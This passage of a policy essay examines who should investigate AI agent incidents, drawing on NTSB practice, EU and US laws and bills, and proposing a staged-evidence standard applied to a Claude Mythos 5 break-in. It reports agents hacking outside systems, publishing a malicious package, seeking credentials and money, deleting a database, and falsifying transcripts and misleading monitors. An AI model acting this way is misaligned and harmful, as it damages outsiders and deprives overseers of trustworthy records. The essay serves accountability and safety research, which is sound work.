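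The board named Uber and Arizona's transport department as contributors to the crash, even though both were parties to the investigation. It also criticised the federal regulator, which belongs to the department that the board left in 1974. But the parties were Uber, Volvo and the state, so none of them represented the driver or Herzberg. After an airline crash, a pilots' union can be a party and can argue against blaming the crew. Nobody had that role in Tempe, where the board listed the driver first among the causes and Uber, her employer, had an interest in that finding.

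### Tesla and Boeing break the rules

Parties also promise not to release information or discuss causes while an investigation is open. In 2018 the NTSB was investigating the crash of a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, when Tesla issued a statement about it. In a letter to Tesla's chief executive, the NTSB (2018) called the statement incomplete and speculative and confirmed that it had removed Tesla as a party. Tesla remained a party to two other investigations.

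Tesla said it had left by choice. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2018), it said an agreement that "prevents public release of information for over a year" was unacceptable and accused the board of caring more about headlines than safety. Tesla's complaint about delay has some merit, since other drivers may need a warning before the final report. But the board can publish verified facts and urgent recommendations during an investigation. A manufacturer that publishes first can select the facts that make its product look safe, and nobody outside the company has the data to correct it.

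In January 2024 a door plug panel blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight. That June, while the investigation was still open, a Boeing executive told journalists about possible causes. Two days later, NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) announced penalties. Boeing would lose access to the information investigators were gathering. The board would also subpoena the company to appear at a hearing, where it could not question other participants.

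In its letter to Boeing, the board wrote that some of what the executive had said was "either inaccurate or unknown to the NTSB", so journalists may have heard facts that Boeing had not given to investigators. It was also the second warning that year. Even then, the NTSB (2024) considered removing Boeing but decided against it, without explaining why. A company that remains a party is still bound by the agreement, whereas Tesla attacked the board in public the day after it was removed.

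Under these rules, the board decides what a company may publish about an open investigation, whereas the terms at OpenAI let the company decide what its investigators could publish about it.

### What carries over to AI agents

Much of the party system would work for AI agents with little change. A developer's engineers could explain the logs and check the factual report, but only the investigator's staff would analyse the cause. The developer could publicly propose its own explanation of the cause. If Anthropic's July finding had been a party's proposal, readers would have known to treat it as one side's case.

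The balance between parties would be harder to reproduce. It might work well in the invoice case, because the developer, the vendor and the wholesaler would each have reason to expose the others' mistakes. But OpenAI had itself trained the model, run the agents and designed the conditions they worked in, and Amazon both sold Kiro and used it. An investigator of such incidents would need the outside experts that RAND recommended, because no other party would know enough to contradict the company.

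AI incidents also leave different evidence from air crashes. Airliners carry flight recorders that meet legal standards, and a wreck is hard to hide, although rudder parts from a crashed United Airlines 737 went missing for months in the 1990s before turning up at a United facility. An AI developer decides what its logs contain and how long to keep them. It can retire the model, as OpenAI did, and the agents may have falsified parts of the record. The Tempe crash is a better guide than an air crash because the most important evidence there was also a company's software log. Investigators could use it only because Uber had recorded it in detail and handed it over.

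Trade secrets need not prevent a detailed public report. The board published Uber's classification errors almost second by second, along with the braking limits that Uber had chosen. Uber had changed that software by then, which may have made disclosure easier. An AI developer could object more strongly if it were still making money from the same model, or if explaining the incident meant revealing training methods that competitors could copy.

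Investigators of AI agent incidents have a large advantage over the board because they can rerun the agent hundreds of times. The board could not repeat the Uber car's collision with Herzberg, so it had to rely on Volvo's simulation. But without access to the model, investigators of an AI agent would be worse off than the board was in Tempe, where it could still examine the car and the road.

Even the board struggles with the number of cases. It estimated that its field investigators travelled to 62% of fatal airplane crashes in 2005, down from 75% in 2001. AI agents can produce incidents far faster than aircraft do, so a body investigating them would have to choose a few serious or unusual cases to investigate and rely on software to sort the rest.

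The board is only beginning to use AI, and staff must declare any use of it. Board official Warren Randolph said in November 2026 that it was using a language model to help transcribe recordings, and that its scientists were responsible for checking the result (Aviation International News' *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026)). Such checking is manageable for a cockpit recording, but no team could check 1,300 long agent transcripts line by line.

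A legal duty to investigate does not guarantee that the public will see the result. Under international rules, countries should generally publish a final report on an air accident within a year. In November 2026, an airline trade association's safety director said that countries publish final reports for only about half of the accidents they investigate under those rules (Claims Journal, *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say*, 2026). China has still not published its final report on the 2022 crash of a China Eastern airliner. The head of the Flight Safety Foundation said that countries usually blame a shortage of expert staff, and that some cases are sensitive because investigators suspect a deliberate crash. A government AI investigator could also run short of experts, and would face similar pressure to stay silent if the agent belonged to the government or to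 a company the government wanted to protect.

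## Laws and bills on who investigates AI incidents

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a body that investigates AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates crashes. Their laws require developers to report some incidents, but mostly leave developers to work out the cause. Several bills in Congress would create an outside investigator. Any that haven't passed by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will have to be reintroduced.

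Companies have been slow to report incidents when they could choose the timing. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked about it.

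| Rules | Who investigates | Who holds the evidence | What triggers a duty | What has to be published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider, with national authorities able to follow up | The provider and the deployer | A serious incident | Nothing |
| EU, largest general models | The developer, with the EU's AI Office able to open an inquiry | The developer | A serious incident | Nothing |
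| California | The law doesn't say | The developer | A "critical safety incident" | A yearly summary without company names |
| US federal practices | The developer | The developer | Nothing, because they are voluntary | Nothing |

### The European Union's two reporting duties

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents and then investigate them. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The provider must report it within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the most serious cases. The provider must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could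 affect a later evaluation of the causes.

That last rule matters because a company that repairs its agent immediately may destroy the evidence of what went wrong. But the provider only has to inform the authorities and doesn't have to wait for their permission. The rule also works poorly for agents when one company sells the product and another supplies the model. In the invoice case, the vendor could preserve its scaffolding while the developer retired the version of the model that had made the payment. The rule probably wouldn't apply in that case anyway, because an agent that pays suppliers probably isn't a high-risk system.

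Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 73 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. Article 73 will have little effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply, so its practical starting date depends on that timetable.

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the Commission. This duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and the office gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can demand documents, test a model itself and appoint independent experts to do so. These powers could give it the access that METR and Redwood Research lacked at OpenAI.

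In an early test of these powers, the AI Office judged OpenAI's report of the attack on Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. They note that OpenAI may not have had to report the attack, because it caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. OpenAI could therefore argue that its report was voluntary.

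### Why California's threshold excluded the Hugging Face attack

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara.

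The reason may be that the Hugging Face attack caused none of the harms in the law's definition of an incident. An incident counts if someone dies or is injured because a developer loses control of a model or an outsider steals or tampers with it. It also counts if it causes harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the law limits to dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

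The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes cases where a test was designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but the outside researchers learned this only on their third visit, weeks after the attack. Someone would still have had to judge whether the falsifications showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Whether an incident is reportable can therefore depend on an investigation that the law doesn't require.

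The report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A company could comply without finding out why its model acted as it did. New York and Illinois have passed laws that shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours from the beginning of 2027, but Fischer and Presta report that these laws use essentially the same definition of a qualifying incident. No breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

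### Washington's voluntary practices of October 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. In response, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts, so it is uncertain what would happen to a developer that refused to disclose an incident.

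In mid-October, three federal agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. They also provide channels for reporting incidents and near misses to them.

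The practices introduce the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company, so it is much wider than California's. But it excludes events whose primary cause was an adversary, such as someone who wrote a prompt injection.

Because of this exclusion, whether an event counts as a control incident depends on what is judged to have caused it. Suppose the forged invoice had been for $90,000, above the wholesaler's limit for payments without human approval, and the agent had paid it in two parts to avoid the approval step. If the fraudster's email told the agent to split the payment, the fraudster was the primary cause and there was no control incident, but if nothing in the email prompted the split, there was one. If the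 email only demanded payment within the hour, either answer is defensible, and the company making the choice may prefer not to have an incident to report.

Another difficulty, according to Hoefer, is that a candid report helps anyone who wants to sue as well as helping to prevent the next incident, because it shows what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Lawyers handling data breaches responded to the same problem by asking investigators not to write reports.

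### The Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2025

The United States has already tried a review board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered created in 2021. Its first members took their seats in February 2022. They came from both government and industry, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. At a U.S. Senate committee hearing in January 2024, the chairman, Gary Peters, compared the board with the NTSB.

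The board had less power and independence than the comparison suggested. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, explains that it couldn't subpoena anyone, so companies were free to refuse their help. It also couldn't choose its own cases, which had to come from the president, the head of homeland security or CISA's director. The NTSB lets companies' experts help establish the facts but keeps them out of the analysis, whereas people from industry sat on the review board itself.

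In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security proposed writing the board into law. The proposal (DHS, 2023) would have required members from outside government to serve unpaid, disclose their finances and stay out of any review in which their employer had a financial interest. The last rule is sensible, but a strict reading could exclude many people, because a company can gain from a finding against a competitor as well as lose from a finding against itself. In AI, where a few developers compete for the same customers, an employee of any of them might have to withdraw from reviews of all the others.

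The board completed three reviews. In the last, published in April 2024, it blamed Microsoft for a "cascade" of avoidable errors that had let a group linked to China read the email of senior American officials. The board had industry members and no power to compel evidence, but it still criticised one of the country's largest companies. Microsoft had a strong reason to cooperate, however, because the government was both the victim and a major customer. An AI developer whose own agent was the attacker would have more to hide and might have less government business to protect.

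In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, saying it wanted to cut costs. They were reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign against American telecommunications networks. Four Democratic senators later asked for the board's return. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted a review of its structure first, complaining that it had "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest". As of November 2026 the board had no members.

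### Two bills for a new board

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 17, 2026. According to Hanson, the bill would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to look for the root causes of incidents and recommend ways to avoid repeating them. The bill went to committee. Robert Silvers, a former chair of the review board, said that many people in cybersecurity hoped the new Congress would take it up.

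The bill's official title leaves the most important questions open: who would sit on the board, whether it could compel evidence, and how it would handle conflicts of interest. Placing the board within CISA is also a weakness, because CISA helped write the October practices and its board might have to report that a company had followed them and still suffered an incident. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation to avoid this kind of conflict.

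Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, had introduced a bill in September for a more independent investigative body, described in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The body would closely resemble the NTSB, except that it would coordinate with the commerce secretary.

| | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's proposed board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Experts from government and industry | Five, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate for five years, with at most three from one party |
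| Access to evidence | Voluntary cooperation | Subpoenas |
| Cases | Significant cyber incidents that officials assign | Hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses |
| Legal blame | No power to impose penalties | No findings of legal fault or liability |
| Status | No members since January 2025 | In committee |

The confirmed, fixed-term members of Markey's board should be harder to dismiss during a review than the old board's members were, but the board would handle a narrow range of cases. It could examine the breach of a federal database, but the attack on Hugging Face would qualify only if officials treated the company as critical infrastructure or the attack as a near miss. The board would almost certainly not investigate the PocketOS incident, in which the company's agent deleted a database without hacking anyone.

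Other bills focus on reporting and on preserving evidence. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the commerce secretary would designate the models that pose significant risks, and their developers would have to report security breaches, safety incidents and dangerous capabilities (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). Moran and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. At least ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control would trigger it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, 2026).

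A second article on the same congressman's site, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), describes the bill's emergency powers. The bill would also require companies to keep forensic records, including the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Investigators could then rerun the agent, if the law also gave them access.

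### Where the outside proposals differ

Four outside proposals call for the government to do more, but they emphasise different parts of the problem. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, focus first on access to evidence. Common Dreams reported in September that they called for a federal investigator with the power to demand it. Their call responds directly to the terms OpenAI set for its outside investigators.

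In his GovAI brief, Kara focuses more on what should happen before anyone demands evidence. He recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve, and that it cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. He also wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent was responsible, which would have helped the Matplotlib maintainer. He would require an independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases, but in his seven main recommendations he doesn't mention subpoenas or say that a government agency should investigate.

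Both approaches are needed, because a subpoena can't recover a transcript that the developer deleted after 30 days, and preserved records don't help an outsider who has no right to see them. If the company commissions an independent investigation, the investigator could also depend on the people who chose it, as in the market for breach investigations.

Kara also recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. Injured people would still be free to sue using the logs if the protection covered only the report, but they would have to bear their losses themselves if it covered the incident.

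Before the 2026 bills, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed mandatory incident reports from companies, voluntary reports of incidents outside that requirement, reports from the public, and an independent agency to find root causes. It drew on the experience of other industries, including healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that couldn't be compared. Reports from the public would be especially useful for agents, because the people an agent harms may notice before its developer does. In July 2026, for example, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic didn't detect it until late September.

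In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wants Congress to investigate and the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Congressional committees already have subpoena power, which the majority usually controls. Casar's party was in the minority when he asked Anthropic for its logs, but it takes control of the House in January. Committees can act sooner than a new board, but they are openly partisan, and a hearing is a poor place to work out why a model made a particular decision.

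The proposals also differ in who they are meant to inform. Kara wants developers to share lessons across the industry and carry out plans to fix their failures, with someone checking that they do. CSET expects its proposed agency to educate the public as well as developers and policymakers. Kara's recommendation alone wouldn't guarantee a published report, because a company could share a technical lesson with its competitors without the public learning which company had failed.

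### Objections to a government investigator

At a House hearing on December 2, Republicans and industry groups argued that the government should use existing laws. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Representative Eric Burlison wanted to know where those laws were inadequate before considering new ones. Burlison also doubted the value of a rule that takes Congress two or three years to write, since the technology may look entirely different by then. That is a good argument against detailed technical requirements, but a weaker one against a board, which could change its methods as agents change.

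Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the hearing that the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents "trace back to human decisions". He argued that people had built the test environments, issued the credentials and set the goals, so the law could hold them to a standard of reasonable care. Human choices did contribute to all of these incidents, but they don't fully explain them. In Anthropic's simulation of its own tests, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions far more often than newer models did under the same conditions. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would still need someone to work out how much the model had contributed.

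Criminal law is a poor substitute for investigating these incidents. The main American computer-crime statute requires intent, and in many of the incidents nobody asked the agent to hack anything. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the statute so that developers are criminally liable for their agents' hacks. That might make developers more careful, but engineers who feared prosecution would have good reason not to talk to an investigator.

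Capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a more serious problem for a new board. According to The Washington Times (2024), conflicts of interest on the review board would be hard to eliminate because cybersecurity experts move between government and companies. AI has the same problem, with fewer experts. Many of the people who can rerun a model and interpret its reasoning work or have worked for a developer, or work for an evaluator that needs developers' cooperation. Conflict-of-interest rules strict enough to keep people from judging companies they recently worked for or with would exclude much of the available talent.

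Scarce expertise also limits how many cases a board could take. The review board finished three reviews in about three years. Subpoenas would not have helped it finish more, though full-time staff might have. Markey's bill provides for engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts, but the board would have to compete for them with companies that can pay much more.

A legal duty to report could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. California's deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches its transcripts has nothing to report. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it was gathering records for METR, and it then chose to search much more widely. If each discovery brought a penalty or a lawsuit, the next company might search less thoroughly. Nobody has measured this effect for AI. Experience in healthcare suggests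 that voluntary reporting misses incidents, and experience in the breach market suggests that fear of lawsuits makes reports less informative, so a legal duty could produce more reports with less information in each.

Secrecy is harder to avoid when reports describe ways to break into computers, because publishing the details could help attackers. The federal process also leads to a defence official and an intelligence agency that are used to keeping secrets. GovAI points out that the public has learned of the recent incidents from companies, their victims, independent researchers and government testers. If developers decided that a confidential report to the federal government was enough, the public could learn less than it does now.

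## A proposed standard, applied to one incident

Current laws and voluntary practices call for developers to report some incidents, but they don't specify who should decide the cause or in what order investigators should see the evidence. The eight rules proposed below address both questions. No organisation has adopted or tested them as a set, but each is based on a failure or success in an earlier case.

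1. The more serious the incident, the less the lead investigator may depend on the companies involved. The US transport board uses manufacturers' engineers to establish the facts and keeps them out of the analysis.
2. Investigators disclose their pay, any free services, and any future work or access they hope to get from those companies. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it used OpenAI's models free of charge and depends on developers for access.
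3. Someone other than the investigated company keeps a copy of the transcripts, settings and logs, and can rerun the same version of the model. The outside researchers at OpenAI could not rerun the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.
4. The company may add questions but may not remove any. OpenAI's terms covered its test and excluded its training.
5. Before opening the transcript, the team writes down several possible causes and what would count against each. In the Mayfield case, FBI examiners found a separate excuse for each mismatch, which is harder to do after saying what a mismatch would mean.
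6. A case manager, who takes no part in the analysis, releases the evidence in stages, and the team records a judgement before each release. The Inspector General could show how Terry Green's reading of the Madrid print had shifted only because the computer search had stored his first markings.
7. A second team examines the same evidence without knowing the first team's finding. Maryland's audit of deaths in custody worked this way and exposed a pattern in years of rulings.
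8. The investigators publish a written report with any dissent, a list of what the company removed, and a note of which findings depend on the removed material. METR negotiated part of this at Anthropic. Lawyers handling data breaches often prevent a report from existing at all.

Applying all eight rules to every deleted file would be absurd, so the requirements rise with the severity of the incident.

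| Level | What happened | Who leads | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A near miss, or damage only to the company whose agent caused it | That company | 5, plus a locked copy of the records |
| Disputed | A customer or outsider lost money or data, or companies disagree about who should pay | An investigator whom the parties choose jointly and pay equally | All except 7 |
| Severe | The agent injured someone, broke into an outsider's systems or deceived the people overseeing it | A body that none of the companies chose or pays | All |

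The level depends only on what the agent did. If it also depended on why, a company could avoid an outside investigation by choosing a convenient cause. The American agencies' definition of a "control incident" has this weakness because it excludes events caused mainly by an attacker.

Until a public body can lead investigations of severe incidents, an evaluator such as METR could lead them, paid from a common fund and under a contract that developers sign before an incident. Anthropic's agreement with METR about the 2026 break-ins already meets much of rule 4. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. But it runs for eight weeks and continues only if both sides agree. Anthropic could therefore end the work before METR is finished, although it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

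### Preparing to investigate the package upload

During a hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI and went on to enter a security company's database. The incident would count as severe because the model entered that database. An outside body would lead the investigation, while Anthropic and Irregular, which built the test, would explain the records and check the facts.

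Rule 3 would be easier to apply here than in most AI incidents, because some of the evidence was never under Anthropic's control. PyPI should have a record of the account and the uploads. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security vendors scanning new software, so some of those vendors probably kept logs too. An investigator could compare these records with the transcript to check that nothing was missing from it.

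The team would then list possible causes. The three types that Ezell and colleagues propose (system, contextual and cognitive) can help it check that the list doesn't contain only faults in the model or only faults in the test.

| Possible cause | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model sincerely believed the false statement that it was offline | It continues just as often after strong signs that the systems are real |
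| It misread evidence in ways that let it finish the task | Fresh copies that have read the same false statement misread the evidence just as often |
| It did not care whether the systems were real | It stops once nobody could doubt that they are |
| The test gave it no legitimate way to finish or give up | It still attacks outsiders when it has an easy way to stop |
| Training had rewarded it for finishing whatever the obstacle | A version without that training behaves the same way |

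Several of these could be true at once, so the team would estimate how much each contributed. The second test would improve on one from Anthropic's September investigation. In that test, the fresh copies had not read the false statement.

### An order for releasing the evidence

| Release | What the team receives | What it records before the next release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions and system state | Commands and the systems' responses, in blocks, without the model's reasoning | What the agent touched, whether it looks real, and the first act that could harm an outsider |
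| 2. Network settings | What the agent could reach, and who configured it | What the open connection explains and what it leaves unexplained |
| 3. Instructions | The full prompt | What the prompt allowed, forbade and left open, and any earlier judgement that has changed |
| 4. Chain of thought | The model's reasoning, including its summaries of its own work | Whether its reasons fit its actions, where it dropped a doubt, and which reruns are needed |
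| 5. Later answers | The model's replies to questions about the run | The exact questions, and how far the replies change with the wording |
| 6. The developer's theory | Anthropic's explanation and the experiments behind it | Agreement or dissent, and what changed anyone's mind |

At every step, each analyst would also record her confidence in each possible cause. The order broadly follows the one forensic scientists recommend, with the least interpreted material first.

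Releasing the actions in blocks guards against hindsight. According to Anthropic's timeline, Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30 and settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69. It spent actions 85 to 560 looking for an email account, a phone number and money, and published the package at around action 1,400. An analyst judging the plan at action 69 cannot yet know that a company's credentials will leak at the end. The actions can never be fully separated from the model's reasoning, because agents also write explanations in code comments and file names.

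The team examines the network settings second so that it doesn't stop looking for other causes once it finds the misconfiguration. Anthropic's own investigators could not have worked in this order, because they found the incident by searching for tests with internet access. A second team could start without knowing that the test had internet access.

The team would design its reruns after reading the chain of thought but before reading the model's later answers, because those answers depend heavily on who asks and how. At action 81, Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing despite that chance, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

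### When to show the instructions

Showing the prompt first helps because an analyst who doesn't know that Mythos 5 was taking part in a hacking exercise would probably mistake its opening commands for a crime. She also can't tell whether the model exceeded its limits without knowing what they were, and here the prompt set no limit on where the model could look for the flag.

But the prompt also contained the false statement that there was no internet access. An analyst who reads this first may excuse the model for missing each later sign of a real system.

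The best compromise is probably to split the prompt. The case manager would begin with one neutral sentence saying that the agent's task was to break into an assigned machine and find a hidden piece of information. The case manager would hold back the rest, including the statement about the internet, until the third release. The opening sentence is an interpretation, so the final report should print it. The second team could receive the full prompt at the start. If the teams then disagreed, the prompt might be the reason, although they could also disagree by chance.

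The order in which an investigator reads the evidence should depend on the question. At PocketOS, one of the first things to establish was whether anyone had told the agent to delete a database, so an investigator there should read the instructions first.

### Where the July finding might have been challenged

Under the proposed rules, a team could have questioned Anthropic's July finding at several points.

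The first would have come before anyone read the model's reasoning. The actions alone show Mythos 5 trying to use credentials for payment processors, searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and registering with a disposable email service. Anthropic itself wrote in July that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise. Analysts who recorded that view at the first release would later have had to explain how the model could reasonably believe it was in a simulation.

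In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 set aside its own objection to publishing the package, partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities securing its connections, which were genuine. If biased reasoning had already been on the list of causes, the team would also have had a reason to ask for a rerun before accepting this explanation.

The developer's theory would have come last. The developer's optimism about newer models was based on one run in which a model stopped on its own, though Anthropic did warn that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. A team that had to say what evidence would count against that optimism might have asked how often the model stopped when the run was repeated.

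A second team might still have agreed with Anthropic. The July investigators had read the most awkward passages and published some of them. They pointed out that hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so such details are weak evidence that a target is real. Seven days would also have been too short for most of the reruns. But a written list of other explanations would have existed when Anthropic published its own explanation.

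### How well AI systems find the cause of a failure

Investigators will delegate much of the reading to AI, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. Researchers have studied a simplified version of this task, automated failure attribution, in which a model reads the transcript of a failed run and names the step that caused the failure.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, with 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and only 14.2% for the right step. Even the three experts who wrote the answer key were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

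Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When. The models identified the right step in 43 to 52% of the short runs, which average nine steps, and in 25 to 39% of the long ones, which average 29. The percentages imply only 28 long runs, so four runs separate the best model from the worst on these. The Mythos 5 transcript is much longer than these runs, with 1,881 actions.

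A more structured procedure also helps. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) had a model check how each decision used the information it relied on. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reached the final answer. Across 1,228 failed runs, these checks raised accuracy by 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points over a single reading. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports a larger gain on a different dataset, from 2–4% for a plain AI judge to 28–31% for a structured method.

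High scores for identifying the step that caused a failure can be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96% of the time on their data. Most of those failures were customer-service runs in which the agent gave up, and the labels put the error at that point by convention. When the researchers replayed all 596 failures, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66. For the other 89%, there may be no good answer to which step caused the failure.

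A further problem is that a decisive error is, by definition, something an agent did. In the invoice case, it could be the failure to check the account number but never the wholesaler's decision to switch off human approval. Some datasets also leave out failures caused by an agent's surroundings. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded runs that failed only because a search service kept timing out. That is sensible in a study of agents' mistakes, but these benchmarks therefore provide little evidence of how well an AI analyst would divide the blame between a model and its surroundings.

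AI investigators that run experiments are closer to what an incident investigation requires. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) built one at Google DeepMind to find out what caused misbehaviour in simulated tasks. They found that making the tasks more realistic and removing nudges to misbehave cut the rate of sabotage almost to zero.

These results suggest five rules for using AI analysts:

- Treat any step that an AI analyst names as a lead, which a person then checks against the transcript.
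- Let the analyst answer that no single step was decisive, or that the cause lay outside the agent.
- Run the analysis with and without the agent's reasoning, and have a person read the passages where the results differ.
- Use models from at least two developers, including one that had no copies in the incident.
- Hide some transcripts with known causes in the workload, and publish how often the analyst got them right and how often a simple rule would have.

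The third rule is needed because an agent's reasoning can both inform and mislead. Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. But in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) removed the agents' reasoning from 311 failed runs of a text game, and the accuracy of three AI judges fell from nearly 60% to under 16%. In those runs the mistake was often in the reasoning itself, so the drop may be smaller elsewhere.

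### Cost, urgency, secrecy and scarce experts

The most obvious objection to the standard is the time it takes. The experts in Who&When spent 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes each. If a typical run had between nine and 29 steps, that is one to three minutes per step. At that pace, one person would need roughly 30 to 95 hours to read the Mythos 5 transcript, and two teams of two would need 120 to 380 hours in total. Reruns would add to this, and the estimate is rough because steps vary greatly in length. That much work seems reasonable for a break-in at an outside company but excessive for a minor incident, so only severe cases need a second team.

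Most urgent decisions don't depend on knowing why the model acted, which weakens the objection from urgency. In July, Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it began its review. Four days later it notified two of the affected organisations, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its finding. It could have done all this without a theory about what the models believed. Some repairs do depend on the cause, and a company may have to guess what it was. In that case, the company should save the old version before making the repair and describe the repair as provisional.

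Secrecy is harder to deal with. Investigators can read sensitive material if they keep it confidential, as METR's agreement with Anthropic allows, so the dispute is mainly about what to publish. Somebody other than the company should decide that. Even then, readers may never see a training method that explains the failure.

There are too few experts without ties to developers to staff every team. But the first three releases mainly require people who can read commands, logs and network settings, which many security specialists who have never worked for an AI company can do. Teams need experts in a model's behaviour mostly for the reruns and the chain of thought. Experts with ties to the company could explain the evidence if they disclosed those ties and had no vote on the cause. This would ease the shortage, but teams would still depend on the developer, since usually only the developer can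 supply the model.

### An experiment to test the staged release

Nobody appears to have measured whether staged release makes people more accurate when they investigate AI agents. Researchers could find out by giving investigators transcripts of failures whose causes they had planted themselves. Four kinds of cause would cover most of the disputes in real incidents:

- The model has a hidden aim. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. Researchers could use similar models as agents.
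- The model makes an innocent mistake that looks the same. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a pair of agents that both send money to the wrong account. One follows a secret instruction to do so. The other is trying to repay a friend, but the researchers have altered the address in its records.
- The information it receives is wrong. *TRACE* (2026) describes a payment agent whose instruction file gave a limit of $50,000 where the company's policy said $25,000, so a $45,000 invoice skipped a review.
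- The surroundings fail, for example because a test that should be offline has an open connection.

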